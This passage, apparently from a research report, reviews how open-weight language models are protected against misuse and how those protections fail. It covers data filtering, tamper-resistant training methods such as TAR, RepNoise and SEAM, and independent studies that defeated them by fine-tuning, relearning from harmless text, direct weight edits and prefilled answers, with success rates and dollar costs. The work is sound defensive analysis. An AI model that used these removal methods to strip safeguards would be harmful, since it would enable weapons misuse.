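Filtering removed 33 per cent of the Anthropic model's above-chance score (2.9 ÷ 8.7). On the full WMDP-Bio test, which includes guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8 per cent and their strongly filtered one 39.9, a loss of 46 per cent by the same formula (12.9 ÷ 27.8). The Anthropic model dropped 3 points rather than 13 mainly because it had little measurable knowledge to lose. The comparison is rough because the two teams covered different domains.

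Their classifiers also differed, and Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's test results can be misleading. The best of the six methods they compared was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions on what to flag. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. When they added the large model as a second check, the performance of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly above that of the unfiltered model on the weapons questions. They suggest this happened because real training documents differed from the AI-written ones used to compare the classifiers.

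OpenAI reported a much weaker effect for gpt-oss. It says it reused its GPT-4o filters on the training data, especially to remove hazardous biological knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. Once o4-mini had been trained not to refuse, the two models did about equally well on biology.

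This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because OpenAI ran a different test. If a hundred documents contain a fact, removing half of them still leaves fifty for the model to learn from. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, which also suggests that filtering would work poorly if a lot of the material stayed in. And o4-mini differed from gpt-oss in ways other than filtering, which could have hidden an effect.

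Because halving the biology data made so little difference, Wallace and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it. This is only mildly reassuring, since it would mean the model had already learned most of what the data could teach it.

| Experiment | Model | What the developer removed | Compared with | Effect on dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
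| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Over 8% of documents (strong filter) | Same model without filtering | 46% of above-chance score lost |
| Chen and colleagues | Medium size, no figure given | Documents above a threshold | Same model without filtering | 33% of above-chance score lost |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | About half of several biology datasets, on top of existing filters | o4-mini | No substantial effect |

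### Larger models

None of these results establishes how well filtering works on the largest models. Gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, and Kimi K3 is about 400 times their size.

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that the effect of filtering grew with size. At 1.8 billion, replacing medical tokens left the model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

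Filtering also held up better than unlearning against attempts to restore the medical knowledge. At the largest model size, restoring the ability took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens for a model trained with medical tokens replaced as for one treated with a leading unlearning method. But the larger the model, the smaller the fraction of its pre-training computation needed to restore the knowledge.

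The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering, how to extend filtering to other languages, and whether models can acquire dangerous abilities from data that a filter rightly judges harmless. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. The paper studies filtering for quality, but its result gives some grounds for concern that such models could learn a dangerous skill from a few dangerous passages among harmless text.

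Developers of large models also have a commercial reason to filter lightly, because they want as much training data as they can get. An inaccurate filter that discards 8 per cent of the data is hard to justify, even if it costs little to run.

### Dangerous text supplied later

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 difficult questions about dangerous biology, each answerable from the abstract of a scientific paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the abstract.

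Circuit breaking, an added safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics, made the models much worse at using the abstracts, and it complemented filtering in other tests. But none of the combinations of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

They argue that a model connected to a search engine may add little danger, since a person who can search for the information can also read it. This argument is most convincing for facts that a novice could find and understand unaided. But a capable model can also search faster than a person, explain a technical paper and combine several sources. Filtering facts out of the training data does not limit these skills, which improve with the model's general ability.

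The problem is worse on a local machine, where the host decides which documents and search tools the model can use. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without ready-made knowledge has to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives a monitoring system more text to detect the task from. But an adversarial host won't run a monitoring system.

The same weakness is useful to cooperative hosts, who can supply the missing knowledge when the model needs it. For example, a hospital whose model knows little virology can give it the relevant papers when a doctor asks a question.

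### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering works less well against tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests, than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained, one of them on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers.

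They suggest that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a developer can find and remove most of it. Insults, by contrast, need no special information, because a model that has learned ordinary language already has the words, and a few examples can show it how to combine them.

Rathi and Radford's work on refusals fits this explanation. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with medical tokens replaced refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. This is surprising because one might expect a model that has never seen a subject to be bad at refusing questions about it. They think the model only had to recognise unfamiliar words. That would not work for toxic text, which consists mostly of familiar words. It also did not work for the model trained with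 whole documents removed, which refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image models still produced unsafe pictures when their training set contained no images that the filter judged unsafe. The rate was 23.1 per cent for a version trained on real web photographs. Later fine-tuning on only safe images increased the rate, whereas harmless fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* did not change dangerous biology scores. Language models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a harmless dataset produces a harmless model.

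### When useful and harmful knowledge overlap

Biological weapons are a comparatively easy case for filtering, because most users never need the most dangerous details. Computer security is harder, because a programmer fixing a flaw has to understand how an attacker could exploit it, and a company testing its own network uses many of the same techniques as a criminal. A filter that removed this knowledge would make the model worse at defending systems and probably at writing secure code.

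None of the experiments described here filtered computer-security material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues labelled documents about hacking as harmless when they trained their classifier, because they were looking only for biology. Their findings therefore don't show how much programming ability a model would lose if a developer used a computer-security filter.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. They suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so the developer could add the missing knowledge later without restarting training.

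Giving trusted users a complete model and everyone else a filtered one suits hosted models better than local ones, because if trusted users can download the complete version, one leaked copy gives everyone the missing knowledge. The developer could publish only the filtered weights and keep the complete model on its own computers, but a hospital or security firm that needed the full knowledge would then have to send the developer its confidential data.

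### What developers disclose

Several developers say they filter their training data, but their descriptions are usually vague. For GPT-5, a hosted model, OpenAI says it uses safety classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate text, sensitive personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. "Filtered for safety" can therefore refer to different kinds of filtering, some of which have little to do with weapons.

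O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering harmful content gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results. EleutherAI says it could be relatively open about *Deep Ignorance* because the knowledge it removed was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A company that filters dangerous material has a better reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of what was removed could help someone restore it. The company could still publish the share of documents removed and the test results with and without the filter.

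Disclosure also matters because a developer can use the same methods to hide information for political reasons. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that data filtering can be used to suppress specific information, and that anyone who manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. A user who downloads the weights cannot easily tell whether a gap in the model's knowledge is a safeguard, an accident or censorship.

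## Training weights to resist modification

When it is too late to filter the training data, a developer can train the finished model further in an attempt to make its safeguards hard to remove. Researchers call the result a tamper-resistant safeguard. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings to weaken its safeguards.

No such safeguard can be permanent, because an attacker with enough money can always train a similar model without it. An essay republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, therefore treats the cost of training a model from scratch as the upper limit on tamper resistance. The real limit is probably lower, since fine-tuning an existing model for misuse requires only the data relevant to that misuse.

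### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands. Each step uses a batch of examples, and batches differ in size, so 500 steps in one experiment may involve several times as much training as 500 in another. Other researchers count examples, tokens, computing time or money. Casper and colleagues list the lack of a common measure among the field's unsolved problems.

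A measure of tamper resistance also has to include the model's ordinary abilities. Overwriting a model's weights with random numbers would make it perfectly tamper-resistant, but also useless. Attacks can damage these abilities too, so Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, count an attack as successful only if the model keeps at least 90 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this condition, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18 per cent on that test, down from the original model's 59. It complied with dangerous requests, but its answers probably wouldn't have been much help to anyone.

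*TamperTest*, a testing framework, scores a model throughout a fine-tuning attack, while most studies test it only before and after. The repeated scores show whether a safeguard failed at step 50 or step 450, which a single test at step 500 cannot.

### How TAR works

The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tested it on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage.

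TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to be tamper-resistant. To suppress dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained the model so that its internal activity on dangerous text resembled random noise. They then repeated the following steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on dangerous material for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
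2. At several points during this attack, measure how dangerous the copy has become.
3. Calculate a change to the original weights that would make the attacked copy safer.
4. Calculate a second change that protects the model's ordinary abilities.
5. Apply both changes to the original weights, throw the copy away and start again. This is the outer loop, which ran 750 times for dangerous knowledge and 100 times for refusals.

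In mathematical terms, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[ L_TR(attack(θ), D_TR) ] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ, D_retain).

The symbols mean:

- θ is the full set of the model's weights.
- attack(θ) is the set of weights that results when a simulated attack fine-tunes θ. The developer draws each attack from a prepared collection.
- E is the average over those attacks.
- D_TR is the material used to check how dangerous the attacked copy is.
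- L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is a number that is lower when the attacked copy is safer.
- D_retain is harmless text, and L_retain is a number that is lower when the model still handles that text well.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each goal counts. Tamirisa and colleagues kept λ_retain at 1 and set λ_TR to 4 for biology and computer security, 3 for chemistry and 0.1 for refusals.

The term that preserves useful ability has two parts:

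L_retain = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ].

Here E is an average over passages x of harmless text, and L_LM measures how badly the model predicts the next token of x. h_θ(x) are the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it reads x, and h_θ₀(x) are the corresponding numbers from the model before the loop began. The second part is the squared distance between the two, so it penalises any change in how the model processes harmless text, even if its predictions stay the same.

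The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An attacker trains the model to predict dangerous text well, so the obvious defence is to reward the original weights when the attacked copy predicts it badly. A model trained this way learned to make the first few steps of an attack go very badly, but the attack then recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. With only four possible tokens, entropy would be highest if each had a 25 per cent chance. Under this rule, the attacked copy eventually did little better than guess at every step of the simulated attack. For refusals, they used a different loss, which is low when the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

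Calculating step 3 exactly would mean tracing 64 updates back through billions of weights. As a shortcut, TAR works out which change would help the attacked copy and applies it to the original. The method still takes a lot of computing power. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Tamirisa and colleagues used eight data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each, and they name larger models as a challenge.

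### What TAR achieved in its creators' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, by default for 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge also used in *Deep Ignorance*. Guessing would score 25 per cent. LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, did best of those they compared with TAR.

| Dangerous subject | No safeguard | LLMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
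|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The attacks restored most of the knowledge that LLMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had suppressed. However, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points on average, far more than filtering did for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1 in the biology experiment brought the general knowledge score back up to 62.5 per cent, but the average score on dangerous biology after attacks was then 39.9 per cent.

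TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts worked on the ordinary Llama model 72.5 per cent of the time and on the TAR version 62 or 64 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures). The TAR version also scored lower for conversation, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with the ordinary model's 8.1.

A cooperative host can still customise a TAR model. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised economics scores by about 5 points and dangerous biology scores by only 2. But if the host's data include some material on the suppressed subject, the model may perform poorly at everything. A hospital that fine-tuned its model on virology papers, for example, could degrade it this way without knowing why.

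TAR protects best against attacks that resemble the ones used in training. A two-stage attack broke an early version, restoring dangerous biology scores to 58.7 per cent. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short form of this attack to the inner loop, the figure fell to 29.7 per cent. Developers can evidently strengthen the defence against a known attack this way. Outside researchers soon tested whether the method also works against unforeseen attacks.

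### Unlearning, RepNoise and SEAM

Unlearning is older and simpler than TAR and the other approaches to the problem. The developer trains a model to do badly on a "forget set" of dangerous text and well on a "retain set" of everything else, usually without simulating any attack. LLMU works this way, and so does the first stage of TAR. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning has been shown to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods.

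In representation noising (RepNoise), introduced in 2024, the developer trains the model so that harmful questions and answers produce something close to random noise in every layer. This is meant to leave no harmful information for an attacker to recover by fine-tuning. RepNoise's creators reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but they acknowledged that fine-tuning with larger updates could break the defence.

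SEAM, from 2025, is a self-destructing model. Its creators accept that an attacker will fine-tune the model and try to make sure that doing so ruins it. In training, a gradient is the list of directions in which to nudge each weight, and a fine-tuning step moves the weights against it to reduce the model's error. Let g_harm be the gradient for harmful answers and g_good the gradient for ordinary tasks. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to improve harmful answers, the error on ordinary tasks changes by about

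−η × ‖g_harm‖ × ‖g_good‖ × cos(g_harm, g_good),

where the double bars stand for a gradient's length and the cosine measures how far the two gradients point the same way, from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Normally the cosine is often positive, so training on one kind of answer can help with the other. SEAM's developers train the weights to push it towards −1. The expression then becomes positive, and each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

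This protection depends on the attacker using fine-tuning. If someone gets the harmful answers in another way, the self-destruction never starts.

### Independent tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR and RepNoise on the models their creators had released. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the creators said the defences could resist, and both defences failed after small changes to the attacks.

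Qi and colleagues first repeated the attacks, running each one five times and shuffling the training examples, which the original tests had kept in the same order. TAR's creators had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised dangerous biology scores to about 45 per cent. For all three, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60 per cent. RepNoise also failed in two of the three settings that Qi and colleagues reran with its creators' own code. The best run matters more than the average because an attacker who fails can try again for very little money.

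Attacks also became more reliable with a standard training program instead of the creators' own, or with a slightly different training schedule. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which would explain why steadier training defeated it. They also criticise how TAR's creators averaged their results. Of the 28 attacks in the original biology tests, 20 were variations on a single one, so the average could look good even if a few attacks nearly always succeeded.

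Their most important result is that TAR and RepNoise left dangerous knowledge in the weights. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its own retain set, which contains none of the knowledge it was supposed to forget, largely restored its dangerous biology score. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Harmless text can't teach a model how to answer dangerous questions, so the knowledge must have been there already. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did not recover in this way.

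An early TAR model's protection failed even without fine-tuning. The model scored about 25 per cent on dangerous biology in the standard test format, but more than 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in Llama's usual chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the fault to dangerous text in their retain data, and retraining fixed it. But the retrained model was oversensitive to harmless biology questions and less useful across a wider range of tasks than the original paper had covered.

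Tamirisa and colleagues also found a software error that had made the order of the examples in their attacks too similar to the order used in training. They now describe TAR's protection as consistent for 500 steps but variable by step 1,000. An earlier version of the paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

Hossain and colleagues tested more defences, but only for protecting refusals, which TAR had never done especially well. They tried nine kinds of attack on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, testing 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how willing, specific and convincing they were. Every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack while keeping most of its general ability. The TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected model. Its MMLU-Pro score had already fallen from 45 to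 about 18 per cent before the attacks, though 8 points of that loss came from not giving answers in the required format.

They then rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. Four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) kept the average score of malicious attacks on the two safety-trained models within 0.04 of the score without a defence. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 per cent to less than 10 per cent, yet attacks still worked. TAR lowered the average attack score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not help on the other two.

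Some defences did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful examples. With tuned settings, Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. These defences could help a cooperative host, such as a company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages that include a few harmful ones. They would do little against an adversarial host, who can use any number of harmful examples.

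These results are consistent with the survey by Casper and colleagues. Developers of defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have found that even the best methods last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Most ordinary safety training and unlearning last dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

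### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

All the defences so far assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests TAR and SEAM against two kinds of attack that need less computation: editing the weights directly, without training, and supplying the start of the model's answer. It reports attack success rates from 16 to 96 per cent across different models and tests.

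The edit was by far the more effective of the two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest model tested. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered before and after the edit, for three public collections.

| Collection | Ordinary model | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

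SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three collections. This is expected, since the edit never triggers SEAM's self-destruction. TAR held up better but scored only 47.4 per cent on MMLU, the general knowledge test, compared with 68 for the ordinary model and 63 for SEAM.

The figures after the edit overstate how easily a single attempt succeeds, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. When they used other requests to choose one version in advance, SEAM answered 58 per cent of BeaverTails requests and 84 per cent of AdvBench requests, but only 8 per cent of HarmBench requests. With ten versions chosen in advance, which an attacker can try unnoticed on their own machine, the HarmBench figure rose to 93 per cent.

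The TAR results are less certain. A second table in the same paper gives 68 per cent for AdvBench and 77 for HarmBench, compared with 62 and 33 in the first. Kuo and colleagues also trained their TAR models with simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues used 64, so the original version might have done better. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, another 2026 study, also argues that users who run a model themselves may not need to change the weights, because they can manipulate prompts or the model's internal activity instead, which takes far fewer resources.

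Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called ART. They borrow TAR's idea of attacking the model during training, but simulate the direct edit instead of fine-tuning. On Gemma3-1B, ART reduced the edit's success rate from 93 to 49 per cent when used alone, from 80 to 64 when added to SEAM and from 76 to 55 when added to TAR. Used alone, it also made the model refuse 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none.

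ART doesn't protect against fine-tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning attacks succeeded about 77 per cent of the time with or without it. Combining TAR with ART lowered this to 43 per cent, but the direct edit still worked 67 per cent of the time. Kuo and colleagues say that none of the defences they tested lowered the success rate to that of an unattacked model.

These are also early results from ART's creators, on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers have not yet tested ART as Qi and colleagues tested TAR, which had also held up well in its creators' tests. In particular, no one has tested ART against attackers who know how it works and design an edit unlike the one simulated in training. It is also unclear how ART would affect a much larger model, or whether a host's ordinary fine-tuning would gradually undo it.

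### What it costs to remove a safeguard

Converting an attack's training steps into money makes it easier to judge how much protection a safeguard gives. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance*, on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, took about 34 processor-hours. The Effective Altruism Forum essay estimates the cost at about $200 but doesn't show how it reached that figure. That would imply about $6 per processor-hour, or about 2 cents per step.

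| Steps | Corresponds to | Processor-hours | Cost at $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | One simulated attack in TAR's training | 0.2 | $1 |
| 500 | TAR's current claim | 1.7 | $10 |
| 5,000 | TAR's original claim | 17 | $102 |
| 10,000 | Longest attack on the filtered models | 34 | $204 |

These figures are rough. O'Brien and colleagues used about 30,500 tokens per step, and steps with more tokens cost more. An attacker may also need several attempts. Searching 40 settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, would cost about $400 at 500 steps each. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

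Larger models cost more to fine-tune. Computation per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use, so the same 10,000 steps on a conventional model with 70 billion parameters would cost about $2,000. According to the essay, however, larger models may need fewer steps because they learn more from each example, and nobody has published measurements of how the number of steps varies with size. In a preliminary test, Hossain and colleagues found models with 32 and 70 billion parameters about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

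Costs also fall over time, whereas a released safeguard stays as it is. If computing gets cheaper by a factor r each year, then keeping removal above an attacker's budget for t years requires

cost of removal today ≥ budget × rᵗ.

The essay considers an attacker with $10,000 and a developer who wants three years of protection. If hardware improvements alone cut the cost of removing a safeguard by a factor of 1.4 a year, removal must cost about $27,000 today. If better training methods count as well, the factor is 4.2 and removal must cost about $740,000. The second figure may be too high, because the faster rate is for training new models to a given standard, and removing a safeguard may not get cheaper as fast. Even the lower figure is more than 130 times the estimated $200.

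Size could make up the difference if removal costs grew quickly enough with it. The essay models this as

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ,

where C is the cost of removal for a model with N parameters, C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀, and k describes how fast the cost grows. Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would reach $27,000 only if k were about 2.1, so that doubling the size more than quadrupled the cost. For a 700-billion-parameter model, k would have to be just over 1.

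### Whom the cost would deter

Anyone who removes a safeguard can post the altered copy for others to download for free. Someone who is merely curious can therefore get a copy even if a removal cost of $10 or $200 would put them off doing it themselves. A tamper-resistant safeguard on a popular model thus has to deter the most determined person who downloads it, and that person may be a hobbyist who enjoys the challenge.

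Such sums would not stop a serious criminal group either. The essay points out that anyone who can pay to make a biological weapon in a laboratory would probably not give up over a $10,000 computing bill. Cybercrime needs no laboratory, so computing would be a larger share of the total cost, but a few hundred dollars is still a small investment.

The need for skill and data might hinder attackers more than the need for computing power. Fine-tuning a model that has been defended against it takes some expertise, though according to the essay, AI agents will probably do more of that work. The need for data is a barrier only if the model lacks the knowledge, as a well-filtered model does. If the knowledge is only hidden, an attacker may be able to restore it by fine-tuning on harmless text, as Qi and colleagues did.

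Tamper-resistant training could be more useful to cooperative hosts, who don't want to lose their safeguards. After harmless fine-tuning, one of the defended Llama models that Hossain and colleagues tested, which uses a method called CRL, had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model. It showed no noticeable loss of general ability, but it did no better than the unprotected model against malicious attacks. The gain is modest, and hosts can also repair accidental damage with a few safety examples, but the training would help hosts who never check for damage.

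### Whether later training can work at all

Some researchers suspect that these failures reflect a basic limit. Casper and colleagues suggest that training applied after pre-training may be unable to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge or make them inaccessible. The tests by Qi and colleagues support this, since harmless text could restore the knowledge despite both defences. Kuo and colleagues similarly conclude from their own experiments that robust safety will require removing harmful knowledge, because simple methods can bring back suppressed knowledge.

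Another difficulty is that TAR, ART and similar methods train a model against chosen attacks, but the owner of a copy can alter the weights in any way. Each new defence has mostly protected against the attacks used in its training but failed against some others.

However, the methods are new, and developers have tried them only on a small scale. TAR's resistance lasted longer when its developers lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64, and they stopped there partly to save computing time. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, running the defences for much longer or using them during pre-training. Kuo and colleagues list more than a dozen defences from 2025 and 2026, some of which try to make fine-tuning numerically difficult. Many of these appear in neither their tests nor those of Hossain and colleagues, so it's too early to say that all of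 them fail.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are another reason for hope. They have the same design as their unfiltered counterparts and almost the same general ability, yet they resisted far longer attacks than any model protected by later training. Weights can therefore be both useful and strongly resistant, at least for a model of that size. The unsolved problem is how to produce such weights from a finished, unfiltered model for much less than the cost of pre-training it again. Casper and colleagues propose studying models that never learned a subject to learn what a defence would have to imitate.

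No method of training weights to resist modification has yet held up in outside tests while leaving the model about as capable as before. The evidence so far therefore supports pessimism about existing methods, but it doesn't show that the goal is impossible. A developer who claims to have succeeded could first test the protected model by fine-tuning it on harmless text. If the dangerous knowledge comes back, the protective training only hid it.

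## Testing a model before release, and releasing it in stages

Before release, developers usually test a model with its safeguards in place. This is roughly the right test for a hosted model, because users can reach it only with those safeguards on. The same test understates the risk of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and use whatever ability is left.

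NIST (2026), the US standards institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 appeared harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well the model does in such tests.

### The steps of a tampering evaluation

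A tampering evaluation is a safety test that testers run after deliberately weakening a model's safeguards. A complete one has six steps:

1. Name the threat. A novice trying to make a known pathogen and a criminal gang looking for holes in company networks call for different tests. A hospital that weakens its model's refusals by accident is a third case, which testers can imitate by fine-tuning on harmless data.
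2. Set the attacker's budget, which includes money, computing time, training data, skill and extra tools such as web search.
3. Weaken the safeguards as far as the budget allows. One failed attack proves little, so testers should try several methods with several settings and keep the worst result.
4. Measure dangerous ability and general ability, because weakening the safeguards can damage both.
5. Compare the result with what the same attacker could already get elsewhere.
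6. Decide whether to release the weights, preferably by a rule written down before the results come in.

The result depends heavily on the budget. Removing the model's refusals takes only a small budget and reveals what the model already knows. With a larger one, testers can also train the model to get better at the dangerous task, so the altered model may end up more capable than the original. Since removing safeguards gets cheaper over time, the budget should also account for future attackers.

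The comparison in step 5 is meant to isolate the effect of the release. Suppose the altered model answers 60 per cent of a set of hard questions about a dangerous subject, and the best open-weight model already available answers 55 per cent. The release then adds only 5 percentage points to what attackers could already get. Hosted models are a less obvious baseline, because their providers can refuse requests and close accounts. To compare ability alone, testers have to remove that difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, did so when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute. It ran the closed American models in the comparison with their surrounding safeguards switched off.

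### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published software that automates steps 3 and 4 (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). They define the safety gap as the difference in a model's usable dangerous ability with and without its safeguards.

Ideally, testers would ask a model realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They use an estimate instead:

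effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

safety gap = effective dangerous capability after removal − effective dangerous capability before removal.

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers rather than refuses. A language model wrote 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and a second model discarded the harmless ones. An automated grader decides whether each reply complies. The toolkit measures accuracy with WMDP, the multiple-choice test used in *Deep Ignorance*. Its questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them, and the toolkit records whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would otherwise have refused.

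The two models in the table are invented. Their accuracies are close to those of the smallest and largest Llama-3 models on the biology questions, and they have the same compliance rates to keep the example simple.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after removal | 55% | 85% |
| Compliance before removal | 4% | 4% |
| Effective dangerous capability before | 0.022 | 0.034 |
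| Compliance after removal | 90% | 90% |
| Effective dangerous capability after | 0.495 | 0.765 |
| Safety gap | 0.473 | 0.731 |

Once its refusals are gone, the larger model is much more dangerous than the smaller one because it gives better answers. A developer who tested only the finished models would see scores of 0.022 and 0.034 and might conclude that both were safe.

Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in five models from Meta's Llama-3 family, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and, for all but the largest model, also by editing the weights directly. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous biology requests, while altered versions complied with up to 95 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed, which fits the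 evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place. The gap between original and altered models widened with size in both families.

With safeguards on, effective dangerous capability stayed about the same at every size, because larger models had learned more but also refused more reliably. A developer who releases increasingly large models could therefore get the same reassuring result each time while the risk from altered copies kept growing.

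### Problems with the measure

The safety gap compares a model only with itself, so a small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. A model with no safeguards has a gap of zero. Unaltered, Llama-3.3-70B complied with far more dangerous requests than other models in its family, which narrows its gap without making it safer. For a release decision, the model's capability after its safeguards are removed matters more than the gap, and that capability still has to be compared with what attackers can already get. The gap is more useful for judging how much of a model's apparent safety depends on safeguards that a host can remove.

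Guessing also inflates the scores. Testers can correct for this by counting only performance above chance, as Chen and colleagues did when they measured the effect of filtering:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75.

After the correction, accuracy in the example is 0.40 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one, and the gaps are 0.344 and 0.688. The larger model's gap is twice the smaller one's, up from about one and a half times before the correction. The toolkit's raw scores may therefore overstate the danger from small models and understate how fast the danger grows with model size.

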